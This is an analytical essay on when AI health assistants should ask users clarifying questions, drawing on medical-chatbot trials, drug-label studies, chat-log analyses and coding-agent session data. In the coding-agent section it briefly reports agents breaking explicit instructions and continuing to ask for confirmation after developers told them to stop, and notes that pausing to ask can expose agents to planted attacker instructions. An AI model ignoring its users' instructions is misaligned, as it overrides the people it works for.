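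Two conversations with GPT-4o show how much one fact can matter. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the participant told to get emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of bleeding around the brain, though Bean and colleagues present the two replies as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages. The advice to lie down was still bad, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are alarming however the headache began. Asking "Did it start suddenly?" would probably have brought out the missing fact, and any participant could have answered from the scenario.

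The article does not report how often the models asked questions. The seven participants who added symptoms did so either because the model had asked or on their own initiative, but the article does not give the number in each group. The trial is therefore good evidence that people leave facts out, but weak evidence about how many of those facts a question would recover. It compared chatbots with search engines, and no group had a chatbot that was told to ask questions first.

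Several participants also made the task harder by asking mostly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed what the model talked about. One seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later.

The models date from 2024, and the researchers collected the data between August and October of that year. Newer models have more medical knowledge, although a lack of knowledge was hardly the problem in this trial. Their replies also seem to include questions more often, judging by the triage replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted, so a repeat of the trial might well find a smaller first loss, but it is less clear that the second would shrink. Participants also earned £2.25 for considering someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache would presumably try harder, but would also be frightened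 and in pain.

The trial also supports the earlier doubts about simulated users. When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did, so a developer who had tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem. The simulated patients' scores on a scenario also did not predict how well people would do on it.

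### A system built to take a history

Bean and colleagues' models were general-purpose chatbots that mostly let the user decide what to mention. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) conducts the interview itself. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues compared it with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and had separate text conversations with AMIE and a doctor, in random order, without knowing which was which.

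AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. To find out whether this came from better questions or better reasoning, the researchers had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. It did about as well as it had with its own. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting information from patients and better at interpreting it. Both usually had enough information for a good diagnosis within the first ten turns, and both got a similar number of words from the actors.

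This result is better than Bean and colleagues' trial would suggest, but the two trials differ in more than the questions. AMIE's patients were actors who had studied a part and were ready to answer when asked. AMIE also made the diagnosis itself, so the second loss, in which people overlook a correct suggestion, couldn't occur. The doctors worked through text chat, which most of them weren't used to, so AMIE was about as good at asking as a doctor who couldn't see or hear the patient. In a further test with simulated patients, AMIE coped with many different personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had limited English.

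A later study with a similar design, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, followed patients over several visits and found AMIE's plans no worse than the doctors'.

### AMIE with patients in a clinic

Actors playing patients can't show what people leave out about their own health. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Google reported in October that *The Lancet* had published the study (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

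Between April and November 2025, 114 patients started a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. A hundred finished it, and 98 of those also saw the doctor. AMIE kept a running list of possible diagnoses and of the information it still lacked, and used both to choose its questions. Before it suggested any diagnosis, it summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct the summary.

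Eight weeks after the appointment, doctors checked each patient's record for the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), in the top three in 73, and first in 55. AMIE hadn't examined the patients or seen their records, so the result fits the older finding that a patient's own account is often enough for a diagnosis. But the patient's doctor had usually received AMIE's list before the appointment, and in about half the cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the doctor.

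Further questions helped only when AMIE's early diagnoses were already good. In the conversations that ended with the correct diagnosis ranked first, its list of possible diagnoses was good early on and improved with each answer. In the others, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start, though AMIE's confidence rose steadily. Brodeur and colleagues compare this with doctors who settle on an explanation too soon. An assistant that assumes a sore leg is a pulled muscle could likewise ask six sensible questions about muscles without checking for other causes.

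For advice about medicines, the most relevant results are the ratings of how well AMIE asked about past illnesses and current medicines. Panels of three doctors read each transcript, and their median ratings were as follows:

| Part of the history | Favourable or very favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past illnesses | 91 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medicines | 90 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
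| Family history | 48 | 3 | 4 | 43 |

These high marks for asking don't measure whether the patients' answers were complete. The raters judged what was in the conversation, so if a patient on apixaban had replied "just vitamins", the transcript would still have shown a thorough question and a clear answer. The clinic had each patient's medication list. Comparing it with what the patient told AMIE would have directly estimated the share of medicines a question brings out, but Brodeur and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

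The study does contain a little evidence that conversation can bring out what forms miss. The clinic excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had booked for a mental health problem. Two patients got past this screening and had to leave the study during the chat, one over a matter related to pregnancy and the other over mental health. In both cases, the reason recorded for the appointment didn't match what the patient wanted to talk about. Two in 114 is a small number, but these are the kinds of facts that a one-line request leaves out.

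A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. According to Brodeur and colleagues, supervisors stepped in with a comment three times, once to ask about symptoms that might have meant an emergency. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to up to six chats. The patients had volunteered and knew that a doctor was watching, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. They had also agreed to be interviewed, unlike someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen on the bus.

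### Reading a label and answering a questionnaire

Before a company can sell a medicine without a prescription in the United States, it may have to show the FDA that ordinary buyers can tell from the label whether the medicine is suitable for them. The label is a conditional answer that buyers must apply to themselves, so studies that test whether they can do this measure much the same thing as the share of affected users who apply an assistant's conditional answer correctly.

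The studies differ in how much participants have to do. In a label comprehension study, they read a draft label and answer questions about imaginary customers. In a self-selection study, they decide whether the medicine is right for *them*, and a clinician checks the decision against their medical history. In an actual use study, they can also buy the medicine and take it home. People who answer correctly about imaginary customers can still misjudge their own case, because they may not know their cholesterol level or may simply want the product.

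Labels work very well for some facts. When the maker of Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, tested its label on women who had had breast cancer, about 97% correctly said that they shouldn't take the pill. FDA reviewers were less happy with the results for unexplained vaginal bleeding, another reason to see a doctor first, because many women who had it thought they could take the pill. A woman who has had breast cancer knows it and recognises the words on the label, but a woman with bleeding has to judge whether it is unexplained.

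Statins, which lower cholesterol, were a harder test. Merck tried to sell a low dose of lovastatin without prescription, and its label told buyers to check their age, cholesterol level and other risk factors, as well as the usual warnings. In the CUSTOM study, published in 2004, more than 3,000 people looked at the product in mock shops, and 1,061 took it home and used it. About one in ten of those users met every condition on the label. FDA advisers voted against the product 20 to 3 in 2005. Merck then revised the label and ran another study, but advisers voted against the product again in 2007, by 10 to 2.

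The buyers were less reckless than the one-in-ten figure suggests. Many of the conditions they missed concerned whether a statin would help them enough, and missing one by a few years of age or a few points of cholesterol endangered nobody. But the conditions were clearly visible on the box, and most people who didn't meet them bought the drug anyway. Pfizer had a similar result with atorvastatin (Lipitor). It gave up trying to sell the drug without a prescription in 2015, after too few of the roughly 1,200 people in a study had their cholesterol tested and acted on the result as the label instructed.

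For its drug rosuvastatin, AstraZeneca used a web application to apply the conditions instead of asking buyers to do it. The application asked buyers for facts, including their age, illnesses, other medicines, blood pressure and cholesterol, and then told them that they could use the drug, should ask a doctor, or should not use it. In a first study of 500 people, which Steven Nissen and colleagues published in 2021, the application's result matched a clinician's in 96.2% of cases.

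The larger trial, TACTiC (Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers), followed in 2024. In it, 1,196 people qualified through the application and took rosuvastatin for up to six months. The initial result agreed with the clinicians' judgment for 90.7% of them. Agreement was 98.1% on a second measure, which accounted for what happened over the rest of the trial. Participants' LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 35.5%.

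Comparing 90.7% with CUSTOM's one in ten can't show that questions work nine times as well as labels, because the studies were twenty years apart, concerned different drugs with different conditions, and recruited different people. A strict reading of every item on a label is also a harsher standard than agreement with a clinician's overall verdict. No trial randomly gave some buyers the label and others the questionnaire for the same drug, which is the comparison that would settle the matter.

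The 90.7% figure also covers only people who got through, so it doesn't show what share of unsuitable people the questions caught. Clinicians disagreed with the initial result for about 111 of the 1,196. Suppose the application should have turned away all 111. The figure would be 90.7% whether the application had correctly turned away another 111 people, catching only half of the unsuitable applicants, or another 2,109, catching 95%.

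The statin studies show that a questionnaire leaves the buyer less to do than a label does. A buyer reading a label has to know the facts, understand the conditions, compare the two and then accept an unwelcome result, while a buyer answering the questionnaire only has to know the facts and answer honestly. Somebody who takes apixaban has to know its name to answer a question about medicines, but doesn't have to know that it is the "blood thinner" on the label.

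In December 2024, the FDA issued a rule that allows this approach. When a label alone isn't enough for people to choose or use a drug correctly, a company can propose an "additional condition for nonprescription use", such as a questionnaire on a website or at a kiosk that every buyer must complete before getting the drug. The same drug can also stay on prescription for people who don't qualify. The rule makes the label the default and adds questions only when the label isn't enough, which is a sensible order for an assistant too. But the rule applies to drug companies, so it doesn't require a chatbot that advises on rosuvastatin to ask questions.

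### How accurately people answer

A question gets information only from people who know the answer and are willing to give it. Fairly often people don't know or won't say, though the facts they don't know differ from the ones they withhold.

Patients hide things from doctors. Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 4,500 American adults in two online samples and asked whether they had ever kept any of seven kinds of relevant information from a clinician. In one sample 61% said they had, and in the other 81% did. They most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice, and next most often that they hadn't understood the instructions. Most of those who had hidden something said they didn't want to be judged or lectured. These percentages cover a lifetime of appointments, so the chance that a person hides a given fact at any one appointment is much lower.

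People may be franker with a machine than with a person. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan (2007) reviewed decades of survey research and concluded that people admit to more drug use and other sensitive behaviour when they fill in the answers themselves than when an interviewer asks. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of the listener more directly by having participants talk about their health and feelings with the same kind of animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a person was controlling it, and others believed it was automatic. Those who thought it was automatic were less afraid of disclosing things and showed more sadness.

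That advantage depends on the user believing that nobody else is reading. In the Boston clinic, fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. They had good reason to be careful, since a doctor was watching and another would get the transcript. A pregnant user who shares an account with her family has a similar reason to be careful. A conditional answer may suit her better than a question because she can apply it without telling anyone she is pregnant.

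Honest mistakes are probably the larger problem for medicines. Olaf Klungel and colleagues (2000) compared Dutch patients' questionnaires with their pharmacy records. Patients reported about nine in ten of the drugs covered by questions about particular conditions, such as high blood pressure, but only about four in ten of those covered by an open question about any other medicines. Part of the gap must come from the drugs themselves, since people remember a daily blood pressure tablet better than an occasional cream. But the gap also suggests that asking "Do you take anything to prevent blood clots, such as warfarin or apixaban?" will catch many people who would answer "no" to "Any other medicines?"

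Other facts have their own patterns:

- **Pregnancy.** Amy Branum and Katherine Ahrens (2017) found that American women learned of a pregnancy at five and a half weeks on average, and that nearly a quarter learned at seven weeks or later. A question will miss some very early pregnancies. It should miss few of those past 20 weeks, when the FDA's warning about ibuprofen begins.
- **A child's weight.** Reviews of emergency care suggest that parents' guesses are within 10% of the true weight in roughly three-quarters of cases. That is close enough for many medicines, and better than most formulas based on age.
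- **Kidney disease.** The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that as many as nine in ten American adults with chronic kidney disease don't know they have it. Most of them have a mild form, and people with severe disease are much more likely to know.

### Realistic values for the two shares

No trial has taken a single fact and measured both how many affected users an AI assistant would catch by asking about it and how many it would catch by giving a conditional answer. Estimates of these two shares have to come from related evidence, and they vary so much between facts that a single figure for either would be misleading.

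It looks reasonable to assume that a question will bring out a fact 90% of the time when the person knows the fact, the question names it, and they have no reason to hide it. Late pregnancy mostly meets these conditions, and so do regular medicines if the assistant asks about them by purpose or by name. For a vague question about "other medicines", a figure nearer 40% may be more realistic. For kidney disease, the share could be as low as 10%. These figures apply only to people who answer, as trial participants nearly always do.

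The evidence for conditional answers is more scattered. In Bean and colleagues' trial, at most about half of the participants whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant medical condition named one, which happens to match the 50% in the worked example. But choosing the right diagnosis from a list is harder than noticing the word "pregnant" when you are pregnant. The breast cancer result suggests that people can apply a clear condition nearly perfectly. However, the women in that study had been asked to read the label and decide, while in a chat the condition may appear four paragraphs below the dose.

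Putting different values into the formula, with the same harm and burden as before, shows how much depends on this:

| Share a question catches | Share a conditional answer catches | Asking is better when the chance of the fact is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 1.25% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 50% | Never |

If a short, prominent warning about pregnancy worked for 80% of pregnant users, a 4% chance of pregnancy would no longer justify a question. The assistant could just open with "Don't take this if you're pregnant". The case for asking about blood thinners is stronger, because many people who take apixaban wouldn't realise that a warning about "anticoagulants" applies to them. If the assistant asks which medicines they take, it can check for blood thinners itself. A warning that listed the common names would reduce the advantage of asking.

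The last row is a reason to avoid broad questions such as "Any health conditions or other medicines?", which may catch fewer people than a good warning. For undiagnosed kidney disease, both shares are close to zero, but the assistant can still protect people who don't know they are at risk by advising only the lowest dose for the shortest time.

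## Real conversations and reported harms

Chat logs record what people ask without an assigned scenario, but they seldom include the details users leave out.

### Donated ChatGPT conversations

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They recruited the participants through Clickworker, a site for small online jobs. A script on each person's computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. The histories ran from December 2022 to February 2026 and contained 202,590 conversations. Of these, 15,555 conversations from 754 people were about health.

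Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored ChatGPT's health replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, and 3 or below counted as high-risk. The median score was 6 in every country, so most replies looked safe. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. It was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information.

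These figures are based on a model's ratings of text and don't count people who were harmed. One author read 400 of the conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that Gemini had marked as high-risk, which suggests few false alarms. Gemini may have missed others, since the doctors in Afrasyab's study failed many more replies than AI judges did. The donors were crowdworkers willing to sell their chat histories, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men, so the rates don't describe whole countries. The newest model in the data, GPT-5.2, is about a year old.

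### Scoring the same replies with the user's history

In 5,657 of the health conversations, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as an illness, a habit or a family problem. GPT-5-mini collected these details into a profile, and Gemini scored the same conversations again using the profile.

| Country | Conversations with a profile | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile | Low-risk conversations that became high-risk |
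|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |
| All | 5,657 | 29.3% | 44.9% | 25.8% |

One user in India wanted to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises. Gemini first rated the conversation a 6, mentioning only a minor risk of injury from poor form. The user's profile included surgery on the small intestine, after which heavy lifting can cause a hernia or internal tearing. With that information, Gemini rated the same advice a 1.

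Without the profile, Gemini assumed the user was a healthy adult, much as ChatGPT had. A grader that shares the assistant's default assumption can't detect when that assumption is wrong. Advice that is unsafe for a particular user is hardest for such a grader to detect when it suits most people, which is probably why fitness conversations changed most. Their high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country.

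Part of the increase may come from other changes in the second prompt. Besides receiving the profile, Gemini had to go through the user's possible vulnerabilities before scoring, and could take a point off the overall score for a vulnerable user or add one for a user with strong resources. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge this difference, but point out that Gemini also rated the likelihood of harm, its severity and the quality of the warnings on the same scales in both prompts, and that all three ratings moved towards greater risk.

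That answer deals with the one-point adjustment, which applied only to the overall score. It is less convincing about the list of vulnerabilities, since a grader that has just searched for reasons to worry might mark everything more harshly. Scoring each reply with a stranger's profile as well would have helped separate harsher grading from real dangers. Still, 11.4% of the 1,757 conversations that first scored a perfect 7 fell to 3 or below, which is a lot to attribute to the wording of a prompt. The profiles probably revealed real dangers, but the overall rise of 15.6 points could be an overestimate.

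The study also doesn't show how many of these users a clarifying question would have helped. Its list of 12 faults includes missing warnings and referrals, but not missing questions.

### Memory and records in place of questions

In the high-risk cases they examined, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the user had usually mentioned the important fact already, either in the same conversation or in an earlier one. An assistant that looks a fact up doesn't have to interrupt anyone, and this works even for users who have no idea that the fact matters. (ChatGPT couldn't always have done so, because it had no memory between conversations in 2022 and 2023.)

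But an assistant often has no earlier information about the user to draw on. Only 36% of the health conversations came after the user had revealed anything that could go in a profile, and in Nigeria the figure was 19%. Even then, the profile might contain only the user's job or religion. In the other 64%, an assistant with perfect memory of past chats would still have had to ask or guess.

The study's profiles could also become outdated, because new details were added but nothing removed old ones that no longer applied, such as a medicine the user had stopped taking. GPT-5-mini was supposed to keep only lasting traits, so it might have left out a pregnancy or a two-week course of tablets.

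A memory can also describe the wrong person. GPT-5-mini was instructed to treat each conversation as being about one user, yet only 46% to 64% of the health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11% of the health conversations women had were about a dependent. If a mother asks about her son's asthma, the assistant could record asthma in her own profile and might later give her a needless warning about taking ibuprofen.

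A connected medical record is better for diagnoses and test results, and may include a poor kidney result that nobody has explained to the patient. It is worse at showing what the patient takes, because it can list tablets they stopped taking months ago and will usually omit the ibuprofen they bought at a supermarket.

An old health record is more useful for what it mentions than for what it omits. If a record from last year mentions apixaban, the assistant has good reason to be careful until the user says otherwise. But a record that doesn't mention pregnancy is hardly evidence that the user isn't pregnant now. An assistant could therefore confirm what it finds with the user and treat anything it doesn't find as unknown.

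Checking advice against a profile also reduces privacy, because the assistant has to keep and read more personal information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control. Expiry would also help with outdated facts, but it could delete facts that still matter, such as a penicillin allergy.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

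*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre; the normal maximum is 7.3 mg. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

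The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

A New York Post headline blamed "dangerous ChatGPT advice". Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the headline for sensationalising a less dramatic article. The doctors had no access to the conversation, so they couldn't tell what the man typed, what ChatGPT replied, or whether it asked him anything. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors think this was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

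The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5, one of the two versions he might have used, what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and said that context matters. It gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would have done.

The decisive fact was that the man planned to eat the substitute. He seems to have had no reason to hide this, so asking "What is it for?" would probably have revealed it. A conditional answer might also have worked if it had said plainly that bromide is poisonous to eat. His medical record wouldn't have helped, because he had no previous illness. A general question might not have helped either, since he said when he arrived at the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements. He was already paranoid by then, but he may also have left out the sodium bromide because he thought of it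 as a kind of salt.

A single case can show that an injury like this is possible, but not how common such injuries are or whether the man would have eaten something else if ChatGPT had asked a question. He had already decided on the experiment, and people also get bromide poisoning from medicines and supplements with no chatbot involved.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company trains its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Such a prompt might have protected this man, but only if he had followed it. In October 2026, Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four current chatbots. None repeated the mistake, and Illingworth was more concerned about what their answers left out. The test was informal, and the case had been in the news for over a year, so their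 answers may reflect that coverage.

### How often users leave out context

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied about 11,000 health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. They give examples of users leaving out context but don't report how often this happens. In one example, a user asked how to lower a certain lab value and mentioned only later that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

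The researchers looked for people who asked for a diagnosis or treatment and then added medical details in a later message. This method can find an omission only if the user later corrects it. In 55% of the conversations, the user sent a single message, leaving no later message to search. Someone who took the suggested dose and never came back would look the same as someone who had nothing to add. To measure how often users leave out medical details, researchers would need a second source, such as the user's medical record.

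In the logs, about 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a named drug would work for the user's condition. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these, and both judged the treatment the user had in mind inappropriate in 18. Pharmacy staff tend to ask fewer questions when a customer names a product, and it would be unfortunate if assistants did the same.

All the conversations are in English, and some are several years old. Users who know that researchers may publish their chats are probably less open about embarrassing facts. Paruchuri and colleagues also couldn't always tell a patient from a student, or from someone posing as a doctor to get a franker answer.

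### How often deployed assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in logs from two chat services running older OpenAI models, assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users did so in 6%. People playing the assistant in a comparison set also clarified in 2% of turns, so the chatbots' low rate is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. The larger difference was in follow-ups, which request further information. "Are you pregnant?" would probably count as one. Users made about 16 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. In 45% of turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had requested instead of asking.

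More recent figures come mainly from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude classified the sessions. Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

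Independent logs suggest that Claude Code seldom asks questions. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents between January and September 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, which they describe as much lower than Anthropic's figure. Users interrupted it slightly more often than it asked, whereas Anthropic had found the reverse.

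The two groups may have counted differently. Baumann and colleagues illustrate these stops with Claude Code's built-in question tool, so they may have missed questions that Claude Code wrote as ordinary text. The developers they studied had also chosen to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging software.

A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, since few developers would want to approve every file name. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude made roughly 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work in about 400,000 sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), by Tang, Chen and colleagues, gives a better idea of when guessing goes wrong. They examined 20,574 sessions, some from an early release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected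 to something the agent had done.

In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings followed a request with an important gap. Such gaps therefore account for about 12% of the objections. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. Asking would have done little in the largest group, the 38% of episodes in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. Some of those agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

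Tang and colleagues could count a wrong guess only if the developer noticed it and complained, so a similar count of health chats would miss many of the worst guesses.

The newest models may ask clarifying questions more often, though not always about missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test with simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

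## What questions cost the people who are asked

More than half of the questions in PersonaCUABench were about things the user had already said, and such questions waste the user's time. Even when a question is well chosen, the user has to read it, work out the answer and wait for the advice, and may have to reveal something private. Some people give up instead. The formula for deciding when to ask combines all these burdens into a single number, *c*, but some are tiny and others can be larger than they look.

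### Time and effort

An easy question takes a few seconds to answer. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) tested a shopping system that asked yes-or-no questions to find a product the participant had just read about. The median time to answer was five seconds. The earlier comparison between one bleed and many people's time assumed the same figure.

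In one version of the test, the system used the correct answers regardless of what participants replied. Participants answered an average of 11 questions per product, and 14% said they stopped because they were tired of answering. In the other version, the system used their actual replies, 12% of which were wrong. These errors raised the average to 21 questions and the share who stopped from tiredness to 34%. The share who stopped because the questions were irrelevant also rose, from 7% to 22%.

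People probably won't answer 11 questions about a sore back. These participants were paid, and they saw new product pictures after each answer, which showed them whether they were getting closer. A chat user who is asked one question after another sees no such progress.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of people's patience with a current assistant. The 76 participants described a picture for an image generator to reproduce, then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered a median of three questions per picture, even though they expected a bonus for a good match.

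Training a model to ask more useful questions reduced the burden on participants. They answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained model, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Their pictures also matched better. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer replies, so the number of questions is a poor measure of effort. The participants also had the picture in front of them, whereas someone who has to find a medicine packet in another room may need several minutes to answer one question.

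Recovering from an interruption can take far longer than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. This hardly applies to someone who has just asked about ibuprofen and is waiting for a reply, but it matters more when an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then comes back with a question. Pausing to ask can also expose an agent to instructions planted by an attacker, as Sehwag, Shan and colleagues found in *ASPI* (2026).

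### Good and poor questions in web search

Before chat assistants were common, researchers mostly studied clarifying questions in search engines, which show them above the results. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people web search tasks, such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question for that task was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

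| Questions shown during the task | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Time taken | Correct results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 seconds | 1.9 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 90 seconds | 3.0 |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 56 seconds | 1.6 |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 69 seconds | 2.2 |
| One with every search | 3.2 to 3.3 | 102 to 109 seconds | 2.2 to 2.5 |

The satisfaction scores were reported without significance tests, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Still, people seem to have liked good questions and disliked poor ones, and asking a question with every search made the task take much longer. People who saw only middling questions were among the most satisfied but found the fewest correct results, so satisfaction was also an unreliable measure of success.

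An earlier study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), also found that good questions improved both satisfaction and performance. It reported worse results for middling questions, which it found harmful, and concluded that people may be better off with no question than with a middling or poor one. According to *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, specific questions work better than generic ones, and short, ambiguous searches benefit most.

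A poor question may also make people less attentive to what follows. In the Bellevue study, people who saw a good question right after a poor one spent 18 seconds on the results page, compared with 31 seconds if the previous question had also been good. They also found about half as many correct results. The study didn't test this difference directly, but it suggests that an assistant shouldn't open with its least useful question.

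These studies probably understate how much a question burdens the user in chat. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that someone using a search engine can skip the question and go straight to the results, whereas a spoken system has to decide at each step whether to ask or answer. A chat assistant that replies only with a question is closer to the spoken system, because the user gets nothing until they respond. Search records are also hard to interpret. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) explains that clicks can't fully measure satisfaction, because several other things on the page might have satisfied the user.

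### People who leave before the answer

Online surveys give some idea of how many people quit when asked a series of questions. In six web studies of 1,963 students, Michael Hoerger (2010) found that about 10% dropped out almost immediately and roughly another 2% left for every 100 questions. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak (2009) told people at random that a survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started or finished it. Answers to later questions were also quicker, shorter and more alike, so some of those who stayed had stopped trying.

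In online health questionnaires, the relevance of the questions may matter more than their number. Jim McCambridge and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment within a trial of a website for heavy drinkers. Adding 23 or 34 questions instead of 10 did not significantly change how many people returned for follow-up. When the extra questions were about mental health instead of alcohol, about three percentage points fewer people returned, though this difference was only marginally significant.

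The percentages don't apply to chat. Students often take part in studies for course credit, while chat users can easily open another website. But chat users, unlike most survey respondents, want something at the end. The pattern may apply better. If most people who leave do so when they first see a question, the first question drives away many more people than the second, which supports asking for several facts in one short message.

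The closest dropout figure for a medical chat comes from the Boston clinic, where 14 of the 114 patients who started AMIE's interview didn't finish it, two of them because they were ineligible. Those patients had volunteered and had an appointment coming up. Someone who expected a one-line answer about ibuprofen is probably more likely to leave, but by how much is unknown. A developer could measure this by randomly varying whether its assistant asks questions before answering, although it would also need to learn what people did after they left.

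### Privacy and the feeling of being judged

Most people can easily answer "Are you pregnant?", but for a teenager whose parents can read her chats, an honest answer could do far more harm than a few seconds' delay. Users also can't be sure how long a company will keep what they type. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted several months.

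*Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026) found that privacy worries are common among people in Germany. The average scores were 2.69 for data protection and 2.62 for data security on a five-point scale, with lower scores meaning more worry. But after the study accounted for other attitudes, worry about data protection didn't significantly predict who would refuse to use a chatbot that takes medical histories.

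A question can also make people feel accused. A parent who has just found an open packet of tablets might ask how many are dangerous. If the assistant replies "Why do you want to know?", the parent may feel suspected and will lose time. Patients hide things from doctors because they don't want to be judged, so a question that sounds accusing may get a less honest answer.

Sensitive questions may do less harm than people fear. Tommy Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of whether asking people about suicide makes them more likely to think about it, and none found a significant increase. The review is good evidence against avoiding the subject, but it doesn't show whether people like being asked by a chatbot or whether some end the conversation when asked.

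An assistant can make its questions less of a burden by saying why it is asking and letting the user decline to answer. For example, it can tell a teenager, "You don't have to tell me, but if you're pregnant, don't take ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist has recommended it." She then gets the warning without having to say whether she is pregnant.

### Warnings that people learn to ignore

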